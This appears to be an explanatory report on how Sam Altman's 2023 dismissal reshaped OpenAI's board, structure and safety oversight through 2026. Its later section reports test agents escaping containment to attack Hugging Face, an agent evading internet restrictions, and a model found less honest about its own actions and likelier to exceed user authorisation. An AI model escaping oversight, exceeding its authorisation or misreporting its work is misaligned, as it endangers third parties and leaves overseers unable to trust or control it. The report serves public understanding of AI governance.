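Altman is almost certainly harder to dismiss in practice in late 2026 than he was in 2023, and the crisis explains most of that change. Formally, he is probably a little easier to dismiss, for reasons that have little to do with the crisis.

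### The board that took him back

For three and a half months, the board consisted of Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, whom Altman had proposed. In a message that OpenAI published as the new board took over, Altman thanked Taylor and Summers, who were about to oversee an inquiry into him, for having "put their lives on hold" during the crisis. He gave the same thanks to Will Hurd and to Brian Chesky, one of his main advisers that week. Taylor and Summers may only have helped to broker the settlement, as incoming directors might.

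In March 2024 the three directors brought Altman back onto the board and elected three more members. Sue Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman had been Sony's top lawyer, and Fidji Simo ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI cited their experience with large organisations and regulation. None specialised in AI safety, the expertise the old directors had tried for months to add without success.

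By October 2025, when Neowin listed the members, the board had added Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor. Simo had left that year to become an OpenAI executive. Summers has since left too. In July 2026, David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of BNY Mellon, joined the board, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, which relays the Wall Street Journal.

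The New Yorker's investigation, as Tech Brew summarised it, found that the board had been "filled with Altman's allies". That is a fair description of how the new board began, since Altman had a say in its first members and they chose the next ones. It is less convincing as a description of every director. D'Angelo, who voted to fire him, is still there. The OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called, has also appointed to its board Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and one of the four safety candidates the old directors considered in 2023.

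Altman's vote counts for less than it would have on the deadlocked board of 2023, because he is one of about nine members. He attends the company's board meetings only as a nonvoting observer.

The dismissal's clearest effect was the change of directors. Toner and McCauley left the board because the dismissal failed. Before the dismissal, Altman had been trying to remove Toner but was at least one vote short, and nobody was trying to remove McCauley.

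### What WilmerHale found and did not write down

Taylor and Summers made up the special committee that ran the inquiry. They interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The lawyers examined the dismissal, the complaints about management and governance that the old directors had received, and other issues they came across. On 8 March 2024 the committee declared its full confidence in Altman, and OpenAI published a short summary of the findings.

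The finding that helped Altman most was that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This is weaker than it sounds, because nobody had argued that the directors had to dismiss him, and boards often have good reason to dismiss people they could also have kept. It would have been more useful to know whether Altman had told the directors things that were false, for example about the safety reviews, but OpenAI published no finding on that.

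WilmerHale was firmer on motive. It attributed the firing to a loss of trust and found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. Taylor told reporters that the firing was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", OODA Loop reported.

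This is consistent with McCauley's testimony two years later that misleading or missing information about safety reviews had contributed to the decision. A director can stop trusting the person who reports on a product without worrying about the product itself. But few readers of the summary in 2024 could have made that distinction, because OpenAI did not explain why the board had lost trust in Altman. Many would reasonably have concluded that the firing resulted from a personal quarrel.

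It is also unclear whether the lawyers handed over a written report. OODA Loop wrote in March 2024 that they had "submitted their report", which OpenAI would not publish. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that WilmerHale never wrote one, although many employees and executives had expected it to. Altman told the magazine that the new directors received oral briefings on the details, but someone involved disputed this. In its summary, OpenAI mentioned several briefings for the special committee, made up of only Taylor and Summers, and their recommendation to the full board. It did not mention a briefing for Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman or Simo, who joined on the day the review closed.

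Lawyers sometimes avoid written reports because opponents in a lawsuit may try to obtain them. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI at the end of February, and his lawyers would have sought any document that described Altman's conduct. But without a written report, directors who joined later had no record to consult. If an executive brought them a complaint like Murati's, they would have to rely on what Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo remembered, or investigate again.

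The inquiry was a real concession by Altman, who spent more than three months under investigation and without a board seat. The board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, which was relevant to the complaint about the startup fund, and created an anonymous hotline that an executive in Murati's position could have used. But the result left Altman better protected than he would have been without an investigation. He returned to the board the same evening (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*), and OpenAI could answer later accusations by pointing to a completed review.

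### The plan to end the charity's control

When OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's dismissal, it called the non-profit the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". In December 2024, the company proposed to end that role. A new public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, would run the whole business. The non-profit would own shares in the PBC and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

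Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares this plan with the previous structure and with the one OpenAI finally adopted. The campaign opposed the restructuring, but it cites the legal documents closely. By its reading, the plan would have left the non-profit with the powers of a minority shareholder, so nobody acting for the charity could have dismissed Altman or the directors above him.

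OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, not to object. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's review lasted more than a year. In May 2025 OpenAI withdrew part of the plan and announced that the non-profit would stay in control, but it still intended to remove the caps on investors' profits. The California Attorney General (2025) signed an agreement on 27 October under which the non-profit would keep control of the new company, and OpenAI completed the restructuring the next day. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

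The Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. At the end of 2025, its holdings were worth about $167 billion, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

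In 2023 the non-profit reportedly owned only about 2% of the business, but it was entitled to all profit above the caps. Whether it made a good exchange depends on the size of those caps and the terms of the warrant. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not fully disclosed either.

The Foundation gave up more in authority than in money. It no longer manages the business and can no longer dismiss the chief executive directly. It also lost a second source of control over the company, because Microsoft's rights now cover AGI, which the old agreement had excluded. OpenAI nevertheless described the result as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today".

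The crisis probably sped up this restructuring but did not cause it. OpenAI said it needed a corporate structure that could raise capital and attract staff, and it had given much the same reason for creating the capped-profit company in 2019, four years before Altman's firing. Its computing costs kept rising, so it would very likely have wanted to issue ordinary shares eventually. But investors had also seen directors they could not vote out put their entire stake at risk over a weekend, which gave them good reason to ask for more protection before investing again.

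The crisis also changed who decided on OpenAI's restructuring. The non-profit's directors had to give up some of their own authority, and OpenAI reports that they approved the terms unanimously. One of them, D'Angelo, had voted to fire Altman. But Toner and McCauley had risked the company to defend the board's power to supervise it, and had they still been on the board, they would at least have made the vote much harder to win.

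Still, OpenAI did not get what it first asked for. The charity still has some say over who runs the company, which it would have lost if Altman had come out of the crisis able to remake the company as he liked.

### Dismissing him under the new rules

A corporation's directors normally hire and fire its chief executive, so OpenAI Group's directors can dismiss Altman. The Foundation alone appoints those directors and can replace them at any time.

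In 2023 the board could dismiss Altman only if every director other than him and Brockman agreed. If nobody else has left since July, the company's board in late 2026 has eight directors besides Altman, none of whom works for OpenAI. Under a simple majority, five of those eight could dismiss him. The threshold may now be higher, because David Schizer's comparison of the bylaws for Musk's side treated the simple majority as a feature of the old rules. Even a two-thirds rule would require only six of the eight.

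Altman also has less formal influence over who joins the board. Not For Private Gain notes that directors who are not independent, including Altman, cannot sit on the company's audit, pay or nominating committees. The definition of independence is also stricter. In 2023 OpenAI looked at whether directors held equity, and it must now exclude employees and managers from counting as independent. But the company's board decides for itself whether a director's other interests matter.

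The Foundation's board and the company's board have mostly the same members. Only Kolter and Christiano serve on the Foundation's board without a vote on the company's. If the Foundation wanted to replace the company's directors for refusing to dismiss Altman, at least three of its five votes would have to come from people who sat on the company's board. They would have to overrule a decision they had just taken part in, or remove themselves. The Foundation's right to replace directors is therefore a poor safeguard against a company board that is too close to Altman, although it protects both boards well against outsiders. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the non-profit, partly as a defence against a takeover bid by Musk.

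Shareholders can now remove directors of the company by a two-thirds vote, which they could not do in 2023, though they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, the Foundation's original 26% was too small to block a removal by itself, but the other shareholders would have needed about nine in ten of the remaining shares, including Microsoft's. New funding has since diluted the Foundation's holding to about 22.5%, which makes removal slightly easier. Only the Foundation can fill the empty seats. Investors could legally use this power to defend Altman against a hostile board, but it would be far too slow for a crisis like the one in 2023, which lasted five days.

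The company's directors now have to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests only in decisions about safety and security. WilmerHale found that the 2023 dismissal did not arise from safety or security concerns. If the directors dismissed Altman today for the same reasons, shareholders could argue that this was an ordinary business decision and that the directors had to weigh the financial damage. The Foundation's directors still owe their duties to the mission when they appoint or remove members of the company's board.

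But they would be risking far more of the charity's money. At the November 2023 valuation, its 2% stake was worth about $1.7 billion. If a failed dismissal halved the company's value, the Foundation would lose about $70 billion on its shares at their end-2025 value, compared with less than $1 billion on the old stake. (The non-profit's right to profits above the caps would have lost value too, but nobody had put a price on it.) A director who believed the money could do a great deal of good would have an honest reason to hesitate.

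Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. He overlooked Altman's dismissal, the one time the non-profit had tried. But that attempt was over in five days, which supports his view more strongly than if the non-profit had never tried.

The crisis strengthened Altman mainly by showing every director how the staff, the investors and Microsoft reacted when the board fired him, which nobody could have known before November 2023. Directors also know that three of the four who signed the dismissal lost their seats. A second attempt might go differently. OpenAI has grown from 770 employees to about 4,500, many of whom joined after the crisis, and directors who had studied the first attempt would presumably prepare their explanation beforehand. Even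 so, anyone who considers firing him again will first ask who would leave with him.

### No shares

Altman has not gained from the crisis the voting shares that founders usually use to secure their positions. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls Meta because his shares carry a majority of the votes. Altman still has only a small indirect stake in OpenAI, which he calls a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure", so he has almost no votes of his own against a hostile board. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* gives his salary as around $76,000 a year, while Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026.

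Altman now says that he should have taken shares, as Brockman had told him to. In a Vanity Fair interview recorded in September 2026, he called his lack of equity a "big trust-destroying thing". *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reported that when the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he answered that this "would be closer to true". He added that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world and hoped to leave a mark. A chief executive who can't profit much from the company's growth and wants influence more than money is hard to restrain with pay, so a board can restrain him only by threatening his job.

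A public offering would change who he answers to. OpenAI filed for one confidentially in June 2026, and Altman told employees on Slack to expect it "within the next year", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. He also announced another sale of employees' shares, at $687.69 each. In 2023 a planned share sale gave the staff a strong financial reason to want him back, and directors who considered dismissing him around a sale like this one would face the same problem.

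In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. He told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026). *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) likewise reported that he wanted to put safety and alignment first. The Decoder had suggested a commercial reason in June, since OpenAI was still burning cash and its rival Anthropic's growth looked stronger. Both reasons could be true. Altman says that the non-profit will still govern OpenAI after a listing and that the mission will take priority over returns if the two ever conflict.

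The filing and the delay have little to do with the dismissal. OpenAI's need for capital explains the filing, and safety worries and the market in 2026 explain the delay at least as well as anything from 2023.

### The people who had opposed him

When Altman returned, he wrote to staff that he bore Sutskever "zero ill will" and was discussing how Sutskever could continue at OpenAI. Sutskever left in May 2024. His influence had begun to shrink before the dismissal, so the crisis probably hastened a departure that was already likely. Jakub Pachocki, who had resigned in protest at the firing, succeeded him as chief scientist.

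Murati returned to her job as chief technology officer and left in September 2024, for reasons that are less clear. She had complained about Altman for more than a year before the dismissal, then helped to reverse it, and then worked for him for another ten months. Her position may have become impossible once he learned what she had told the directors, or she may simply have wanted to run her own company, as she now does. After she left, no executive who had given the old directors evidence against Altman remained at OpenAI.

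The departures of 2026 don't fit the same pattern. In April, Brad Lightcap moved from chief operating officer to special projects, Simo went on medical leave and Brockman took over the products, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands COO Brad Lightcap’s role*. Simo later stepped back to recover from a chronic illness. In August, Lightcap and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left within days of each other, he after eight years and she after less than one. Lightcap had helped press for a new board in November 2023, so Altman lost an ally from that weekend. Altman attributes the year's exits to fast growth.

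Altman also had to answer in public for the conduct the directors had complained about. In May 2026 Musk's lawyer questioned him under oath about his honesty, and the jury heard Murati, Toner and McCauley describe specific times they believed he had misled people. The trial examined his conduct more thoroughly than the WilmerHale summary had. But the case was decided on a legal time limit, without a ruling on whether he had been truthful, and he kept his job.

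The reshuffles gave Altman and Brockman control of more of the company. The directors had removed both men from the board in 2023, and Brockman has never regained his seat. In August 2026, after the latest exits, Brockman told CNBC that OpenAI had gone through different eras with different leaders. "I'm a constant, Sam [Altman] is a constant," he said, as Mint's *OpenAI leadership exits* reported.

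## What happened to safety work and safety oversight inside OpenAI?

Within a year of Altman's return, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had left OpenAI, the company had dissolved its best-known safety team, and several safety researchers had resigned with public warnings. Some of these losses had causes other than the November 2023 crisis, and by late 2026 OpenAI had safety bodies with more formal power than any it had before the crisis.

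### Safety knowledge on the board

Before the crisis, the three departing directors had done less as overseers than their reputations suggest. Toner, who did the most, knew AI policy from her work at Georgetown. She discovered that the DSB had approved one change to GPT-4 rather than three, and she argued for a safety specialist on the board. McCauley supported her, but there is little public evidence of what McCauley did on her own. Neither was a technical researcher, and there is no sign that either delayed a release.

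Sutskever understood the technology and worked on safety research from July 2023, but he did that research as part of his job as chief scientist. As a director, he wrote a memo, mostly about how Altman managed people, and cast a vote.

The board lost all three as a direct result of the failed dismissal. For about the next nine months, no director specialised in AI safety. Paul Nakasone, who joined in June 2024, had run the National Security Agency and knew computer security. Zico Kolter, who joined that August, was the first new director who researched AI safety, particularly how attackers can make models misbehave.

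Paul Christiano joined the non-profit's board and its safety committee on 9 September 2026. While at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He left in 2021 to found a centre that studies whether models could threaten the people who build them, according to CNMO's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). Apart from Sutskever, nobody on the 2023 board had nearly as much technical knowledge of AI safety.

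Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. In October 2023, Altman had tried to remove Toner from the board over a much milder criticism. The cases differ, since Toner had compared OpenAI unfavourably with a named competitor, and by September 2026 Altman was himself talking about slowing down. Still, OpenAI appointed a director who made this criticism publicly on the day he joined.

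The board has more expertise in AI safety than it did in 2023, but the experts have less power. Toner and McCauley could vote to dismiss the chief executive, but Kolter and Christiano cannot.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI gave the Superalignment team, which Sutskever led with Jan Leike, four years to learn how to control superhuman AI. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The promise did not cover anything OpenAI bought later, so if capacity grew tenfold over the four years, the team's share would fall to 2%.

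Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never came close to receiving even that, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. By then Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time". He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months, sometimes without enough computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

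Leike joined Anthropic soon afterwards, so he had a competitor's interest, but he had no loyalty to the directors who fired Altman and had publicly called on them to resign on 20 November 2023. By his account, the shortage of computing power was worst in the months after the crisis, while the disagreement over priorities began earlier.

The crisis hurt the team mainly because Sutskever did not return to his normal work afterwards. Until then, the team had a co-founder and board member to argue for its share of the chips. Now Leike had to argue with executives who wanted the same chips for ChatGPT and had just won the dispute over Altman's firing. ChatGPT's growth would have squeezed the team anyway, and Sutskever's influence was already shrinking, but the crisis probably brought the team's end forward and may have decided it.

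The link to Altman's firing gets weaker with each later departure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He told Fortune that August that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained, and said the others had given up individually rather than acting together. John Schulman, who took over alignment research from Leike, left for Anthropic the same month and said a lack of support was not his reason. Miles Brundage, who led a team on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 because he wanted more freedom to publish, and OpenAI broke up his team too.

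In July 2026 OpenAI lost its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, as it merged safety with research under a new vice-president. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, called this the latest in a long line of safety exits and disbanded teams. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that one executive would run both groups. A merger can bring safety researchers closer to the models they worry about, or put them under a manager whose main job is to make those models more capable. The reorganization came more than two and a half years after Altman's firing, and nobody has offered evidence that the firing led to it.

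### The exit agreements

The week Leike resigned, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise itself secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose about $1.7 million.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from their promises.

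The documents are from April 2023, so the crisis cannot have caused the agreements, but the agreements make the crisis's effects harder to measure. Before May 2024, people who left OpenAI over safety had a strong financial reason to say nothing, so some of the complaints that appeared that year may have been old ones they could finally voice. The agreements may also have hurt the old board, which badly needed information that did not come through Altman, by discouraging former employees, an obvious source, from speaking.

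### The Preparedness Framework

On 18 December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. Under the first version, the company rated models from low to critical on four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower. Management made the decisions, but the board could reverse them.

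The policy would very likely have appeared without the crisis, although it came out less than a month after Altman's return. OpenAI had announced the Preparedness team that wrote it in October 2023, before the dismissal. The team's leader, Aleksander Mądry, resigned in protest on the night of the firing and came back with Altman. The crisis may have encouraged the company to spell out the board's right to reverse decisions.

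The preparedness team's leadership was less stable than its task required. OpenAI moved Mądry to work on reasoning models, and other researchers left soon after, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast': Sam Altman hires ex-Anthropic engineer*. In February 2026 Altman hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the work, after advertising the job at $550,000 a year. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July.

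OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. Both sides describe specialists who each handle one kind of risk, and they disagree mainly over whether those specialists still form a team. This matters because some risks overlap. For example, a model that can improve itself may also be better at hacking, and someone has to assess the two together.

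### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike's posts. Altman was one of the four directors who led it, so he helped oversee his own decisions. In September, after a 90-day review, OpenAI made it an independent board committee with the power to delay releases. Kolter became chair, joined by D'Angelo, Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, and Altman left the committee. Particle News attributes his removal to concern about conflicts of interest, following criticism of the company's safety practices.

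The new safety committee was a real gain, because the old board had nothing comparable. It is also plausibly connected to November 2023. The failed dismissal sidelined Sutskever, his absence weakened the Superalignment team, and the resignations and criticism of 2024 pushed OpenAI to act. But each step had other causes too, and OpenAI was becoming important enough to need such a committee anyway.

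The committee still relies on managers for information, which was the old directors' main complaint. OpenAI said that under the new arrangement, company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations of major releases, Peters reported. An independent chair can ask better questions, but he can't easily discover what managers left out.

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. The committee had to stay with the non-profit rather than move to the new public benefit corporation. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives everything the directors receive.

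Much of this already existed, as California's agreement shows. The committee kept the powers the board had given it on 15 September 2024, and the new contract with the company was to provide an "effective approval right" over safety and security matters, "consistent with current practice". So the states mainly stopped OpenAI from weakening the committee later. They also required OpenAI to warn them about changes to its governance and to make its senior managers available to meet California's officials every quarter. Page Hedley, a former employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, counted the committee's power to halt releases among the restructuring's "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

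Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* says that Altman's removal and return "kicked off" the restructuring. If so, the crisis indirectly gave the attorneys general a chance to set conditions. But the crisis also helped create the danger that those conditions were meant to contain, so the conditions are hard to count as a gain from the firing.

The states also required more directors who serve only the non-profit. Delaware required at least two within a year, including Kolter, and Christiano's appointment met that condition with about seven weeks to spare. California's wording was stricter, requiring at least one "current" director of the non-profit besides Kolter to serve on that board alone. Christiano was not a director in October 2025, so the agreement, read literally, required an existing director to give up a seat on the company's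 board. Economic Security Project, a member of a coalition critical of OpenAI, has asked Bonta to examine whether the non-profit's governance and compliance with the agreement provide independent oversight.

### Who stopped what in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Over the next ten weeks, OpenAI twice paused some of its training and cancelled a release.

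| Decision | Date announced | Who explained it | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause some training for two weeks and hold back the largest planned run | 18 August | Altman and the company | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a new model, Astra, had critical hacking ability |
| Halt training of the top models on tasks that use outside tools | Late September | The company | An agent got around limits on its internet access |
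| Cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety tests |

Fortune (2026) reported that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. It applied to reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on models intended for release. OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pause development if a model reached the critical level, and on 7 August it concluded that Astra might have. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman presented the pause as the company keeping its promise to step in when capabilities outran safety.

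OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but the dates give some reason to doubt this. If the two-week pause had already ended when OpenAI announced it on 18 August, it began by about 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. The attack probably mattered more than OpenAI admitted, although the company may have had earlier evidence about the model.

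Fifteen state attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI that month, demanding that it stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show they were safe. They also asked it to protect employees who reported harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Researchers inside the AI companies had "a lot of real concern", Dan Shipper, head of the software and media company Every, told Axios in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). His account is second-hand, since he does not work at OpenAI, but it fits the resignations that followed across the industry.

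The August changes also gave staff the power to stop work. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring was a real expense, since OpenAI estimated that it added 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered. But the pause in OpenAI's largest run was brief. The company restarted the run on 28 August, by its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

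By mid-September the political pressure was much stronger. Two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, demanded information on the same day, according to Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Altman had meanwhile suggested a voluntary pause, coordinated with competitors, at a staff meeting, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). But the more immediate cause of the second pause was an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then suspended similar work.

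GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of management acting on its own judgement. No outsider had asked OpenAI to withhold the model, and the evidence against it came from the company's own tests. Jain said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to exceed what a user had authorised, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. It was also better at finishing demanding tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up something its customers wanted. The sacrifice was limited because the company had released two other GPT-6 models the week before and promised more soon, Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported. After that summer, releasing a more deceptive model would also have been commercially reckless.

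The press accounts of these three decisions don't describe any role for Kolter's committee. According to CNMO, the committee has the final say on releases, including GPT-6 Astra's, so it presumably approved that model or at least let it through. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by 10 September, and OpenAI did not answer questions about his position.

His silence does not prove that the committee did nothing. It may have pressed managers in private, and they may have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because they expected the committee to object. But Christiano wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and by that standard the committee deserves no credit for the pauses. On the public evidence, management made all three decisions. The incidents prompted the two pauses, and outside pressure made it harder for OpenAI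 to carry on as before. The link to November 2023 is weak, because a different board would have faced the same escaped agents.

The attack also exposed a gap in the committee's oversight. The states had spelled out its power to halt releases, but the agents did their damage during testing, before any release. California's agreement does cover model development, so the committee had the authority to act, but only if it knew something was wrong. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The old directors had feared that Altman was keeping things from them, whereas in 2026 the managers who were supposed to brief the committee did not know about the attack themselves.

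On 29 September 2026, Greg Brockman signed a White House accord for OpenAI, alongside the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The accord commits the companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. It also provides for a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). OpenAI had already had such a committee for two years, so the auditor was the more useful addition. But the accord is voluntary, and companies face no legal penalty for breaking it. It was a response to the alarm over AI in 2026 and has no obvious connection to Altman's dismissal.

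The states that approved OpenAI's restructuring have since investigated or sued the company. Delaware served it with an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2 November 2026). In October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". On 16 November 2026, he sued both the company and the non-profit that is supposed to supervise it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Department of Justice, 2026) alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaping agents for weeks before the attack. He blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*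 (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

No court has ruled on these allegations. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices, which would give an outsider the kind of power over OpenAI that its directors had on paper in 2023.

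## Did the affair discredit people who warn about AI risk?

It did among some investors and technologists, at least for a while. In November 2023 they blamed the dismissal on effective altruists and on "doomers", a mocking name for people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. There is much less evidence that voters or lawmakers agreed. By the summer of 2026 the heads of some leading AI companies were voicing similar worries about AI, though the affair probably had little to do with that.

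### Doomers against builders

On the day of the dismissal, the natural guess was a scandal. Tsai (2023), in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI*, quoted the directors' announcement and wrote that it sounded as if there was "something really bad". That night, according to Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?*, sources told the technology journalist Kara Swisher that Altman's pursuit of profit and speed had clashed with a non-profit side that wanted more caution. One person on Altman's side called the firing a coup, and another person thought it was the right move. Effective altruists quickly saw the connection to themselves. On their forum, a commenter pointed out in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* that two of the four remaining directors, Toner and McCauley, had ties to the movement.

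The directors had written only about Altman's candour, but within days people who had never spoken to them were attributing the firing to the directors' beliefs. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had a large investment in OpenAI to defend, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, and its misapplication, could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He mocked Toner's job title and argued that the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones. That argument would protect almost any founder from almost any board, so it has little to do with Altman in particular.

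The Daily Beast ran the headline *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*. Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* was ruder. The essayist thought the weekend had made more of Silicon Valley aware of a "bizarre class of people", variously called safetyists, decels (short for decelerationists), doomers and effective altruists, and described them as prone to panic and fantasy. The essayist conceded that these groups only partly overlap and that the labels did not fit every director. The labels fitted at most two of the four, or three if Sutskever's work on controlling AI counts.

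People had some reason to believe the story. The directors hadn't explained themselves, and The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* reported at the time that gossip took over because nobody seemed to know what Altman had been less than candid about. Effective altruism was also already in disgrace. Its best-known supporter, Sam Bankman-Fried, had run the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, and a jury had convicted him of fraud two weeks before Altman's dismissal. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* said the movement's reputation had "cratered" the year before.

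The directors then made the story more plausible. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had publicly argued for slowing AI down, and the press reported Toner's remark that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The Daily Beast's writer pointed to both. A reader who knew only these facts could reasonably suspect that the directors wanted to stop OpenAI's work, although Shear denied it and the later testimony doesn't support it.

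Some people who saw a fight over speed did not take Altman's side. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* called the result a "resounding victory" for effective accelerationists, who want to build technology as fast as possible. It said a group of extremely rich people had "defanged" a non-profit because they disliked its decision about one employee. The writer exaggerated in saying that OpenAI had to oust its entire board, since D'Angelo stayed. Like Khosla's, the article also makes the doubtful assumption that the two sides were fighting over how fast to build AI.

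All of this is commentary by people with a platform, so it doesn't show what share of the coverage blamed doomers or how many readers were persuaded. It is better evidence about the technology industry, where at least one prominent investor made the charge under his own name while the crisis was still going on.

### What voters told pollsters

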